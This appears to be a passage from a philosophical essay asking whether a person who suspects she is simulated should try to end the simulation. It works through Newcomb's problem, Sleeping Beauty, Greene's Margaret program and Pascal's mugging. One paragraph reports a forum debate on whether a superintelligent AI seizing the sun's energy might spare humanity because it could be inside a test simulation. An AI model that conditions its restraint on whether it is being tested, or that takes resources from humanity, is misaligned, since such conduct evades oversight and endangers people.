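His other example is a choice between weeding his garden and reading Borges over a cup of tea. He imagines that each was worth 3 units, but that most of weeding's value lay in the future. He then allowed for a 1% chance that some radical possibility was true, in which case the future benefits had a 50% chance of never arriving. This lowered the value of reading to 2.995 and of weeding to 2.980, so he read the book. The doubt mattered only because the options were so close. If the future benefits of weeding had been worth 4.02 units instead of 4, he should have weeded.

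A small doubt about reality therefore tends to favour pleasures now over benefits later, but it doesn't especially favour trying to end the simulation. If someone has a free minute and a slight belief that shutdown would be good, the doubt might lead her to ask for a shutdown, but it could equally lead her to spend the minute enjoying her tea.

Even a fairly large probability that we live in a simulation gives a person no reason to act unless she can change what happens in it. On a turbulent flight into New York, Schwitzgebel put his chance of dying in a crash at about one in a million. He then realized his chance of dying that day because he was in a brief simulation should be at least ten times as high. But he couldn't think of anything that would improve his chances in either case, so he sat still.

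He finds that his doubts work well enough in practice when an act is "safe, optional, low-stakes, playful". Saying a sentence to an empty room may fit this description if nobody is listening, but if somebody is, the stakes include everyone's life. Bostrom gives more conventional advice for people who suspect they are in a simulation: brush your teeth, get enough sleep and be kind to people and animals. He thinks the arguments for behaving differently are weak and partly cancel one another out.

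Forum users have had a similar dispute about whether an extremely powerful AI would spare humanity. The Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's light, so an AI that wanted to capture the rest could leave us our share and lose very little. One participant argued that the AI might assign a higher probability than that to being in a simulation where somebody was testing whether it would spare its creators, and so it might spare us just in case. Others replied that the AI would also have to weigh many other unlikely possibilities, such as the surviving humans building a rival AI or the test rewarding it for using every available resource. The participant answered that the possible tests could reward either sparing humanity or destroying it, which left the outcome uncertain. But that concedes much of the objection, because a one-in-a-billion chance of a reward for mercy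 is no reason to spare anyone if there is a two-in-a-billion chance of an equal reward for ruthlessness.

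## What changes if many copies make the same choice

The calculations so far count only the effects of one person's attempt. But if simulators run our century many times, as Bostrom's argument suggests they might, many of the runs could contain someone with the same memories and thoughts, facing the same decision. In his Center on Long-Term Risk paper, Tomasik defines a copy as any physical structure whose decision-making mirrors your own, so it makes the same decisions you do. A copy needs to share only what you currently sense and do, so one copy might be in base reality and another in a simulation that ends in an hour.

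Whether she should take the copies into account depends on which decision theory she accepts. Under causal decision theory, the value of an act depends on what it causes. Her request doesn't cause anyone in another simulation to speak, so she should ignore the copies. Under evidential decision theory, the value of an act depends on how good the outcomes it is evidence for are. Her asking for a shutdown is nearly conclusive evidence that her copies ask too, so she should count what all of them achieve.

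The standard example of this dispute is Newcomb's problem. A woman sees $1,000 in a transparent box, next to an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. A powerful predictor put the million there only if it predicted that she would take only the opaque box. An evidential reasoner takes only that box, because people who do so end up rich. A causal reasoner takes both, because nothing she does now can change their contents.

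Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine a way to narrow the gap, in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* The predictor may have simulated her to find out what she would do, so she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, then even by causal reasoning, the expected gain from taking only the opaque box instead of both is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500.

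### Margaret's program

Margaret, the programmer whose choice would be evidence about her own situation, is a computer scientist in Greene's paper. She is writing a program that will simulate her past life millions of times, with different starting conditions and chance events. Each run takes a few seconds, but the Margaret inside can't tell it from base reality. To prevent endless nesting, the program terminates any run in which the simulated Margaret decides to use her own version of it. In every other run she lives out a natural lifespan.

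Margaret finishes the program and must decide whether to use it. She would find the results immensely rewarding, but using it will end her life if she is already in a simulation. Greene gives a value of 1 to using the program in base reality, −1 to using it in a simulation, and 0 to not using it. He deliberately makes the reward unrealistically large compared with the loss.

Evidential decision theory recommends against using it. If Margaret uses the program, the Margaret in base reality must have used it as well, so there are millions of simulated Margarets. With exactly a million of them, all choosing alike, her chance of being the original is 1 in 1,000,001 and the expected value of using the program is about −0.999998. The copies don't even need to agree very often. If only one in a thousand simulated Margarets decided to use it, there would still be a thousand doomed ones for the one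 original. (The numbers of copies are illustrative.)

Causal decision theory gives no such clear answer. It tells her to use the program only if she thinks the chance that it would terminate her is below 50%. But the more she leans towards using it, the more confident she becomes that she is simulated, and the worse the idea looks. If she then leans against it, she becomes more confident that she is in base reality, and using it looks attractive again. Greene reports that, on the views of the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, the theory recommends neither option. He compares the case to one from Andy Egan, about a man who would like to press a button that kills all psychopaths but is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Egan and others think pressing the button is plainly irrational, and Greene thinks the same of using the program.

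If Margaret refuses for reasons that would equally persuade a Margaret in base reality, her refusal is also evidence that nobody used the program, and so that she is not in one of its runs. Greene concludes that she has a strong reason not to write the program at all.

Greene thinks similar reasoning applies to civilizations that could run ancestor simulations, though he admits that we can't be certain nested simulations lead to termination. Our simulators may also be less careful than we are, in which case our restraint would be weaker evidence that we are unsimulated. He points out that this would remove the instability and strengthen the case for restraint, because we would still fear termination after deciding to hold back.

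### Reversing the payoffs

Greene does not consider the case where the person at the keyboard wants any simulation she is in to be shut down. If she turned out to be in base reality, she would regret having created millions of simulated lives.

| | Margaret | Someone who wants a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the program in base reality | 1 | −1 |
| Uses the program in a simulation | −1 | 1 |
| Doesn't use it | 0 | 0 |

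With these values, evidential decision theory recommends using the program, with an expected value of about 0.999998. Causal decision theory no longer keeps reversing its recommendation, but it has two stable answers. If she expects to use the program, she thinks she is probably simulated, which makes using it look good. If she expects not to use it, she thinks she is probably in base reality, which makes using it look bad.

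However, the table covers only what happens to her own world. Someone who wants less suffering everywhere should compare all the lives that exist in each case. If she and everyone who reasons like her refuse, there are no simulated Margarets to rescue. If they all go ahead, a million simulated people live through everything before the decision, and then the program ends their lives. She may welcome each termination, but the policy that leads to them also creates the simulations. An evidential reasoner who cares about total suffering should therefore refuse.

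This objection applies to nested simulations as a route to shutdown only if the people running the simulations reason like Margaret. If they are strangers with their own motives, her decision to build simulations gives her little evidence about whether they built any. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, rejects the common assumption that running simulations ourselves must increase the odds that we are in one. It does increase the odds for Margaret, because in the story her simulator would be another Margaret, but we have no such information about ours.

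A spoken request is different, because it creates no simulated people and someone in base reality can make the request just as easily. If simulated and unsimulated people are equally likely to ask, asking is no evidence either way and *s* does not change. Asking would be evidence of being simulated if simulators liked to simulate people who make such requests. If simulated people were twice as likely to ask, for example, asking would raise her *s* from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 500, a small change compared with Margaret's. The possible number of copies matters more to a request than this change in *s*.

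### Two ways of counting observers

How likely she is to be one of the copies depends on how one resolves a dispute that philosophers usually illustrate with the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2011) describes the problem as follows. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

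Some people answer one half, because Beauty knew she would wake up whatever happened, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. This reasoning follows the self-sampling assumption, which leaves the probabilities of the possible worlds unchanged and treats you as a random observer within whichever world is real. Others answer one third, because there are three possible awakenings and only one follows heads. They accept the self-indication assumption, which treats you as a random draw from all the observers who might exist, so it gives more weight to worlds that contain more observers.

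Let *p* be the chance that *N* simulated copies of her exist beside one original. If they don't exist, she is the only one. The two methods give:

- Random observer within each world: *s* = *pN* / (*N* + 1)
- More weight to worlds with more observers: *s* = *pN* / (1 + *pN*)

Both formulas apply to an example from Cooper and colleagues, in which the predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor simulates the woman once. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the box at random. So *p* is 1/2 and *N* is 1, and the chance that she is the simulation is 1/4 by the first formula and 1/3 by the second.

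When *N* is large, the two methods give very different answers. For example, if *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *N* is 1 million (both invented numbers), the first method gives an *s* of about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. Two people who agree about what simulators are likely to do could therefore disagree about their own situation, with one almost certain she is not in a simulation and the other almost certain she is. By the second method, a person is probably not in a simulation only if *pN* is less than 1, so with a million copies *p* must be below 1 in a million.

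The second formula looks the same as the fraction in Bostrom's argument, but there *p* was the share of civilizations that run simulations. If we knew that one civilization in a thousand ran a million simulations, both methods would give 0.999, because most people in that world would be simulated. The methods disagree only when *p* represents uncertainty about which world is real. Thomas bases his version of the argument on the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, calculated on the assumption that he is unsimulated. He does not need to be confident that the ratio is high. In the example, the expected ratio is *pN*, or 1,000, even though there are probably no copies.

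Both methods have problems. The first requires her to say which observers she might have been, and the probabilities depend on her answer. The second could make her nearly certain of any theory, however far-fetched, that contained enough copies of her.

### Counting the copies once

Fortunately she may not need to settle this dispute before she decides. Suppose she uses the first method but, as an evidential reasoner, counts the choices of all her copies together. With probability 1 − *p* she is alone, and the attempt costs *c*. With probability *p* there are *N* simulated copies, each with an expected gain of *qV* − *h* in its own simulation, and *N* + 1 people who each pay *c*. Adding these up, the attempts are worth making if

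*pN*(*qV* − *h*) > (1 + *pN*)*c*

Suppose she is a causal reasoner who uses the second method. She ignores the copies' choices and asks only whether *s*(*qV* − *h*) is greater than *c*. Since *s* equals *pN* / (1 + *pN*), multiplying both sides by 1 + *pN* gives the same rule as before. No source contains this derivation for a shutdown, but it is an instance of a general pattern. Armstrong notes that an evidential reasoner who uses the first method generally makes the same decision as a causal reasoner who uses the second. They agree because the evidential reasoner multiplies by the number of copies when she adds up the effects, and the causal reasoner's probabilities already include that multiplication.

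In the earlier example, *qV* was 8 life-years, *c* was one minute and *s* was 1 in 1,000, so the expected gain was about 4,200 times the cost. If that *s* came from a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million copies, the new rule gives an expected gain of 8,000 life-years and an expected cost of 1,001 minutes. The gain is then about 4.2 million times the cost. If the lives are good, the expected loss grows by the same factor. This is about the most that copies can change the result, because when *pN* is large the rule reduces to whether *qV* − *h* is greater than *c*, as it would if she were certain of being simulated.

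The increase also depends on what she cares about. Armstrong distinguishes people who want to maximize everyone's total wellbeing from those who want to maximize the average. If she averages the gains and losses over everyone in her position, she divides the result in the populous world by *N* + 1, and the rule becomes *pN* / (*N* + 1) × (*qV* − *h*) > *c*. That is the rule for a causal reasoner who uses the first method, so the expected gain is back to 4,200 times the cost. (He doesn't apply the distinction to shutdown.)

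It is a mistake to both weight worlds by their number of observers and add up all the copies' choices, because this counts the copies twice. Suppose *p* is one in a trillion and *N* is a million, so *pN* is one in a million. Under the rule above, *qV* − *h* must be about a million times *c* to justify the attempt. With both corrections it needs to be only twice *c*, because the first makes the populous world a million times more likely and the second multiplies its benefits by a million.

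Sleeping Beauty can lose money if she both gives tails a chance of 2/3 and counts what she would win at both awakenings. DiGiovanni (2024) describes a pair of bets, taken from the philosopher Briggs, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. On Sunday the experimenters offer Beauty a bet that pays $15 on heads and costs $15 on tails. At each awakening they offer one that costs $20 on heads and pays $5 on tails. They add a little to each bet to make it attractive. If she accepts every bet, she loses about $5 however the coin lands. With only one of the two corrections, she would refuse the second bet. With both, a 2/3 chance of winning $5 twice equals a 1/3 chance of losing $20, so the small extra amount is enough to make her accept.

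DiGiovanni nevertheless defends using both. He argues that how likely a world is and how much one's choice influences in that world are separate questions, and he sees no reason why an answer to one should change the other. Beauty would refuse the combination if she could bind herself on Sunday, but if she couldn't, she should act on what she believes when she wakes. He also points out that the objection assumes people in the same situation choose identically and care about one another equally, and he finds it odd that Beauty's beliefs about a coin should depend on whether she is selfish.

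DiGiovanni may be right that such beliefs are reasonable. But someone deciding whether people like her should attempt a shutdown is choosing a policy for all of them, much as Beauty would on Sunday. By his own account, Beauty would refuse to count twice when choosing a policy.

### Tomasik's calculation for ordinary good deeds

Tomasik also considers a person's copies when he compares helping in the present with working on the far future. Because he expects most simulations of our period to be short, work on the far future does good only when the unsimulated copies do it, while help in the present does good whichever copy gives it.

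He estimates three quantities:

- Influencing a given amount of future experience is 10^4 times as important as influencing the same amount today, since some future minds may feel far more intensely.
- Efforts aimed at the far future are only 10^−3 times as likely to succeed. He multiplies a factor of 0.1, for not knowing which acts will help, by 0.01 for the chance that later generations undo the work.
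- About 10^−6 of all future experience will occur in simulations of planets at our stage. He allows 10^−4 for simulations of the past in general and gives 1% of those to this period.

The value of far-future work relative to present help is then 10^4 × 10^−3 / 10^−6, or 10^7. The size of the future hardly affects this result, because a larger future means more at stake for an unsimulated person but also more computing power, and so more simulated copies helping in the present.

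Tomasik does the calculation twice, first as a causal reasoner who might be any one of her copies, and then by adding up what all the copies do. Both calculations give the same ratio. He can use the first method of counting in the causal version because he takes the number of simulations as given, which leaves no doubt about which world is real.

He thinks his argument works even if the simulation hypothesis has only a 1% or 0.01% chance of being true. If we were certain that no simulations like ours existed, his formula would make far-future work at least 10^31 times as valuable as present help. By his rough adjustment, a 1% chance that such simulations are reasonably common lowers this to about 10^9 times. He gives the formulas but not these two results. He stresses that all the inputs are guesses and that other plausible inputs would favour present help.

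An attempt at shutdown is a third kind of act, since it can do good only when simulated copies make it. Having many copies therefore removes the discount for a small *s* but gives the attempt no other advantage over present help. If a million copies ask for a shutdown, each gives up a minute it could have spent comforting somebody. Far-future work might be an even better use of that minute. If Tomasik's ratio of 10 million held in the example above, a minute of such work would be worth more than twice as much as the request, which was worth 4.2 million times a minute of present help.

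### Copies that choose differently or add nothing

All this assumes that the copies choose as she does. Simulators who vary the starting conditions, as Margaret's program does, would mostly produce people who resemble her without thinking exactly as she does. Only those whose choice would match hers, whichever way she chose, belong in *N*. If that is true of one in a thousand of the million simulated people, *pN* falls from 1,000 to 1, and under the rule she counts as having a 50% chance of being simulated. If it is true of only one of them, that chance is back to about 0.001. A person who has worked through a long calculation about shutdown probably has fewer such matches than someone deciding whether to help a neighbour.

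Cooper and colleagues show how to treat some partial connections. They model a coin-tossing predictor that is right 75% of the time as a perfect simulation that runs half the time, so it counts as a 50% chance of one copy. But in some cases where a slight change in the decision-maker's own tendency could make the others switch abruptly, no reasonable way of counting observers makes causal reasoning agree with the best overall plan.

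The combined effect of the copies' efforts may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study the same two pairings of decision theory and belief in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). The pairings lead to the same stable strategies in some games, but they can differ when a player may face the same decision twice without knowing it. To take an example not from the paper, suppose that two copies share a machine and the simulators will stop it only if both ask. A causal reasoner who expects the other to stay silent gains nothing by asking, so both may stay silent. An evidential reasoner treats the two choices as one, and makes the request if a shutdown would be worth two requests. The simulators might also mistake a million identical requests for a bug and filter them out.

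Even if the copies all act alike, their worlds may be duplicates. On the view that duplicates add no value, the attempts have to stop every run to achieve anything. If two sets of simulators respond independently, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping, the chance that both stop is one in 10^18. If all the simulators are certain to respond identically, the runs stop together, but the benefit counts only once. The expected gain is then *p* × *qV*, or 2.9 days, the same as without copies.

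Tomasik repeats Bostrom's objections to this view and also argues that what counts as a duplicate is partly a matter of opinion. Two laptops on opposite sides of the world can run the same program with the same logical behaviour, yet they are made of different matter and are in different surroundings.

Tomasik also discusses a proposal to give people less moral weight the more information it takes to pick them out from everyone else who exists. Picking out one of a million copies takes about 20 extra binary digits. If each digit halves a person's weight, each copy counts for about a millionth of a person, and all million together count for about one. (These figures are not Tomasik's.) He replies that the proposal would also reduce the weight of people in the far future, so it does not clearly change his comparison. It would make more difference to an attempted shutdown, because the simulated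 people would lose most of their weight while the original, who can only waste a minute by trying, would keep hers.

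## Whether very small probabilities should guide action

In the example with 8 billion lives, expected value favoured spending a minute on an attempt with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. The rule sets no limit on how long the odds can be. Suppose the simulation would otherwise go on to contain 10^52 people, and a shutdown would spare each of them a year of misery. Someone who put *s* × *q* at 1 in 10^40 would still expect to spare them a trillion life-years, so she should devote her whole life to the attempt. If those years would be happy, everyone else should devote their lives to stopping her. (The numbers are illustrative.)

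Such conclusions rest on fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good can outweigh any modest good that is certain.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks Pascal for his wallet anyway, and promises to repay him tomorrow by magic. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes. The money is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days. Pascal believes in maximizing expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

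Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem, had already described a version that involves a simulation. In Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal’s Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our world to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. Yudkowsky worries that the size of a threat can grow much faster than its complexity. In his notation, one extra symbol turns 7.6 trillion into a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion layers high. If a slightly more complicated story is only slightly less probable, the stakes will always grow faster than the probability falls.

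Like Pascal's mugging, a shutdown attempt involves a small, certain loss and a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, but nobody is making her an offer. That removes one reason for suspicion. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) points out that a being with vast powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence that the mugger lacks them. But she also lacks the testimony Pascal has, since nobody has told her that simulators respond to requests. Her case is closer to the one in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), which replaces the mugger's magic with realistic, minute chances that everyday acts will affect humanity's distant future.

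Her stakes are also limited by the size of the simulation. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky says he would simply put the chance that Bostrom's mugger is honest below 1 in 10^18, which is low enough to make the offer a bad one. She could likewise put *s* × *q* below 2.4 in 10^16 and refuse to spend the minute. But she would need a reason for so low a number other than not wanting to make the attempt.

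### Why long odds might be worth taking

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with $2,000. A malaria charity would certainly use the money to prevent one death. A research project would almost certainly achieve nothing, but it might make infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Like most people, Wilkinson finds it counterintuitive to choose the research, but he doesn't trust this intuition because people judge small probabilities poorly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

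These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that one in a trillion might as well be zero. But Wilkinson notes that people also overestimate some probabilities because examples come easily to mind, and the end of the world is easy to imagine.

One of his arguments for fanaticism, which *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* outlines, doesn't assume that we should maximize expected value. It works in steps:

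1. Compare saving one life for certain with a 99.9999% chance of saving vastly more, say 10 billion. The gamble seems better.
2. Reduce the chance by another millionth of its value and multiply the number of lives by 10 billion again. The new gamble seems better than the last.
3. Keep going. After about 28 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion.
4. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain.

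The argument relies on two principles. Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Minimal Tradeoffs means that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for some slight reduction in its probability.

By the last step, the number of lives at stake has more than 270 million digits, and no simulation of our world would involve nearly that many lives. So the argument shows that some benefit would be large enough to justify a one-in-a-trillion gamble, but it doesn't show that a year's relief for 8 billion people is large enough.

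A version with larger steps gets that far. It starts with one minute of certain relief, and each step halves the chance and multiplies the relief by 2.4. No source uses this sequence. After 40 steps, the gamble offers a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of about 3.1 billion years of relief. The attempt offers more relief at slightly better odds, so anyone who accepts all 40 trades should make the attempt. But these trades are much easier to refuse than Wilkinson's, and a cautious person might reject the first one.

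Beckstead and Thomas (2021) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that we must choose between three unattractive kinds of theory. A reckless theory accepts the gamble at the end of such a sequence. A timid theory at some point turns down an enormous increase in the payoff to avoid a minute increase in risk. Any other theory has to give up transitivity.

One way to be timid is to cap how much any outcome can matter. If a shutdown could count for at most a million life-years, the expected gain from the attempt would be about 32 seconds, less than the minute it would take her, so she should spend that minute on something else. But with a cap that low, a year of misery for 8 billion people would be no worse than a year of misery for a million.

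A ceiling on the total value of the world also has the strange consequence that the value of adding lives depends on the distant past, because extra lives add less value as the total approaches the ceiling. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which they cannot affect. He defends this argument against recent objections in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

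There may be a position between accepting gambles on very small probabilities and rejecting them. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that people who generally reject fanaticism must give up some very plausible principles. Otherwise, they will prefer each new option to the last and end up with one they consider worse than the first. He suggests that sceptics should instead adopt permissivism, which leaves some options unranked. On that view, someone who is probably not in a simulation might be allowed, but not required, to try to end one.

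### Why it might be better to ignore them

The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks we should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, partly because we only live once. Someone who makes thousands of ordinary bets can expect good and bad luck to even out, but someone asking for a simulation to be shut down cannot make enough attempts for that to happen. Even if she asked once a minute, day and night, for 80 years, the chance that any of her roughly 42 million requests worked would be about 1 in 24,000, assuming the requests are independent if there is a simulation. Monton's reason is a strong objection to devoting a life to the attempt, since that life would almost certainly be wasted, but a much weaker objection to spending a single minute on it.

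It is also hard to say how small a probability must be before one can ignore it. Monton derives a threshold from what he would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and doubles with each further toss. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Monton would pay $50, which implies that he ignores chances below about one in 2 quadrillion. A chance of one in a trillion is about 2,000 times as large, so by his threshold she should still take the attempt seriously.

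Someone else might set the threshold at one in a million, and no fact seems to make either figure correct. Wherever the threshold is, a slight drop in an attempt's probability of success could take it from being worth a great deal of effort to being worth none.

Small chances can also add up. Petra Kosonen and Richard Chappell discuss an asteroid that will kill everyone unless somebody deflects it. A billion people can each fire a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of working. If they all fire, they have about a 63% chance of saving the world, but nobody will fire if they all ignore chances below 1 in 100 million.

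Requests for shutdown could add up in the same way, but only if there is a simulation. With *s* at 1 in 1,000 and *q* at 1 in a billion, a billion independent requests would have a combined chance of about 1 in 1,600. If people ignore such chances, those who want a shutdown will pass up this one, and those who fear a shutdown will do nothing about a 1 in 1,600 risk of everyone dying. (Neither Kosonen nor Chappell applies the case to simulations.)

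Treating small chances as zero also makes it impossible to choose between them. Suppose two ways of making a request took equally long, but one was twice as likely to work. If she treated both chances as zero, she would have no reason to prefer either. She could use tiny probabilities only to break ties, which would favour an attempt that cost nothing, provided that shutdown would be good and *h* was zero. But it would be odd to care about a one-in-a-trillion chance when trying costs nothing and ignore it when trying costs a penny.

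### Which probability to test

A threshold can give different answers depending on whether she applies it to *s*, to *q* or to their product. These are the results for the running example:

| Ignore chances below | *s* (1 in 1,000) | *q* (1 in a billion) | *s* × *q* (1 in a trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| One in 10 billion | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
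| One in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts | Counts |

With a threshold of one in a million, she can take the simulation hypothesis seriously and still ignore the attempt. Someone who put *s* at one in a billion and *q* at one in a thousand would ignore the hypothesis itself, even though the attempt would have the same overall chance of working.

She should test the product of the factors rather than each factor separately, because otherwise she could pass any test by dividing the route to shutdown into enough steps. For example, a run of 40 heads has a chance of about 1 in 1.1 trillion, even though each toss has a one-half chance of landing heads.

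But the product also depends on how she describes the outcome. A shutdown at one particular second is much less likely than a shutdown at some time this year, and if she describes outcomes finely enough, each will fall below the threshold. Kosonen raises this problem for the simplest kind of discounting, which drops each improbable outcome separately. An alternative, tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end if their combined probability is small enough. This groups equally good shutdowns together, whenever they happen.

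Even then, the result can depend on risks that have nothing to do with her. Suppose that if we live in a simulation, there is a 1% chance that it will end this year anyway. With *s* at 1 in 1,000, the overall chance of a shutdown this year is 1 in 100,000. A rule that ignores outcomes below one in a million does not ignore this one, so the extra one-in-a-trillion chance from her attempt counts in full. If the simulation were otherwise certain to keep running, the same rule would ignore the same increase. She could avoid this by ignoring small changes in probability rather than improbable outcomes, but then nobody should fire a missile at the asteroid, even if it already had some chance of missing. (These applications to shutdown are not Kosonen's.)

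### Long odds and vague odds

Suppose someone has a machine that would relieve 8 billion people of a year's misery if a fair coin landed heads 40 times in a row. The odds are long, but she knows them. If she refused to spend a minute tossing the coin, she would be following a rule of ignoring small chances. The objections about arbitrary thresholds and accumulating chances apply most strongly to that kind of refusal.

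With simulators, she doesn't know the odds. Monton calls such probabilities amorphous, because we cannot give precise, well-considered numbers to so many remote possibilities. A ruler marked only in centimetres can show that a shelf is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, she has observed nothing that could distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance that an attempt succeeds from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because it depends on how small a difference in probability her evidence can support.

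Vague evidence doesn't automatically justify rounding a probability down to zero. If the missiles' chance of success were somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million, people could just as well round up. Rounding up would also be safer, because wasting some missiles is much less bad than letting everyone die. With a shutdown, it's unclear which way of rounding is safer, because *q* could be negative and people disagree about whether *V* is positive or negative.

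The case for treating a very small probability as zero is much stronger for *q* than for *s*. Bostrom's argument gives a person at least some reason to put *s* above zero, but she often has no evidence even about whether trying to end the simulation makes shutdown more or less likely. Treating *q* as zero then fairly reflects what she knows, and it doesn't require her to treat *s* as zero too.

Monton also thinks we should prefer life-changing decisions that we would not reverse if our probabilities changed slightly. A worldwide campaign for shutdown would fail this test if a small shift in our view of whether life is worth living changed the sign of *V*. Saying one sentence is not a life-changing decision for the speaker, although it would end everybody's life if it succeeded.

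She could decide in advance how to handle such calculations. Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two consider how far this will help him plan to avoid future muggings. She might plan to spend nothing on an act unless she has evidence that it would make shutdown more likely rather than less. She could still toss the coin, because those odds don't depend on guesses about anyone's motives.

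### Simulators who would do the opposite

Blaise Pascal argued that we should bet on God because the expected value is infinite if we do and finite if we don't. The many-gods objection is that other possible gods might reward different behaviour, such as Yudkowsky's "Professor God", who admits only atheists to heaven.

The same problem arises with simulators. For any simulators who would respond to an act by stopping the simulation, she can imagine others who would prolong it, perhaps because the act interested them. Hiller and Hasan make a similar reply to the mugger, who draws attention to one remote possibility and leaves out its opposite. Another stranger might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, and Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise.

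They don't think Pascal should ignore a possibility just because it is improbable. He may ignore it if an equally probable and equally valuable possibility favoring the opposite choice cancels it out. If improbability were enough, he could ignore almost any possibility by dividing it into small enough parts. For instance, the chance that the mugger will knock him out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute. But stepping back reduces the chance for every one of those moments, and nothing favoring staying put offsets that, so Pascal should step back.

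A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* applied similar reasoning to simulations. Typing QWERTYUIOP could conceivably cause enormous suffering in the simulators' world, but it could just as easily prevent some, so the reader saw no reason to avoid typing it. Another reader replied that a threat is different because people keep their word more often than chance.

A request for shutdown gives more reason to expect a particular outcome than a random string of letters does, but less than a threat does. If the simulators understand the request and care about what people inside want, it gives some reason to expect them to stop the simulation rather than prolong it. Evidence that they wanted to study people who make such requests would suggest the opposite. Without evidence about their motives, the possibilities roughly cancel.

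Yudkowsky objects that the possibilities of saving people and of killing them would never cancel exactly. Even if the two had seemed equally likely beforehand, a mugger's promise to save people would make one at least slightly more likely than the other. If the stakes are large enough, that slight difference is enough to determine what one should do.

When the stakes are limited, roughly equal chances of a good and a bad reaction may be enough to make a request not worthwhile. Suppose the simulators can react only by stopping a simulation that has a year left or by adding another year just like it. If the chance of any reaction is one in a billion, a request that takes a minute is worth making if stopping accounts for more than about 50.012% of that chance. If the chance of a reaction is one in a trillion, stopping must account for more than about 62%. Both figures again assume 8 billion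 bad lives and an *s* of 1 in 1,000. She would need considerably better evidence about the simulators' motives to justify the 62% figure.

The two reactions may also differ in the size of their effects. Stopping a simulation with one year left prevents only one year of life, but the simulators could prolong it by a million years. If prolonging it that much were one-millionth as likely as stopping it, the expected benefit of the request would be cancelled. Someone who thinks the lives are good could use the same possibility to argue for asking, so the argument depends mostly on which extreme reaction one happens to think of.

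### Greene's reply

According to Greene, the most common response to his argument against simulation experiments is that it repeats Pascal's Wager. He replies that the standard objections to the Wager don't apply:

- Some people give God a probability of zero. But someone who was equally certain that we don't live in a simulation would have no reason to test for one.
- Infinite rewards may make no sense. Greene's argument needs only a very large but finite loss.
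- Other gods might offer infinite rewards too. This objection works because even a tiny chance of another infinite reward is enough to upset Pascal's calculation, which is not true of finite rewards.

Greene adds that he has a specific hypothesis, that we live in an ancestor simulation that will end if certain things happen. If Pascal had pointed to a specific God that he thought probable and that offered finite rewards, nothing in his argument would have been wrong in principle, and people could simply have debated the evidence and the values.

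The point about finite stakes also applies to someone who wants a shutdown. But it doesn't answer Pascal's mugging, because Bostrom's mugger promises only a finite reward too. Even when the stakes are finite, a decision can depend almost entirely on a tiny probability.

The point about a specific hypothesis applies only to some attempts. Greene bases his account on what programmers and researchers do now, so his reply covers attempts to overload the computer or ruin the simulators' research better than it covers a spoken request. He offers no mechanism by which a request would work. He thinks Hanson's advice on how to please simulators is closer to Pascal's Wager, although Hanson's rewards are finite too. Asking the simulators to stop, or trying to annoy them, also depends on guessing what they like. Most of the attempts that are easiest to defend against the many-gods objection are therefore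 expensive.

### The leverage penalty

Another response to the mugger is to believe his promises less the bigger they get. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries this, but each time the mugger finds a way to raise the stakes, Pascal has to make the probability fall faster. The mugger complains, with some justification, that Pascal is choosing the numbers just to keep his wallet.

Hanson has suggested an independent reason to lower the probability, which *Pascal’s Muggle* calls a leverage penalty. Only a few people in any large group can be solely responsible for the fate of the whole group. Before considering any other evidence, a randomly chosen person should therefore put the chance of controlling the fate of *X* people at roughly 1 in *X*. If a mugger claims she can save ten times as many people, the claim becomes ten times less probable, and the expected number of people saved stays the same.

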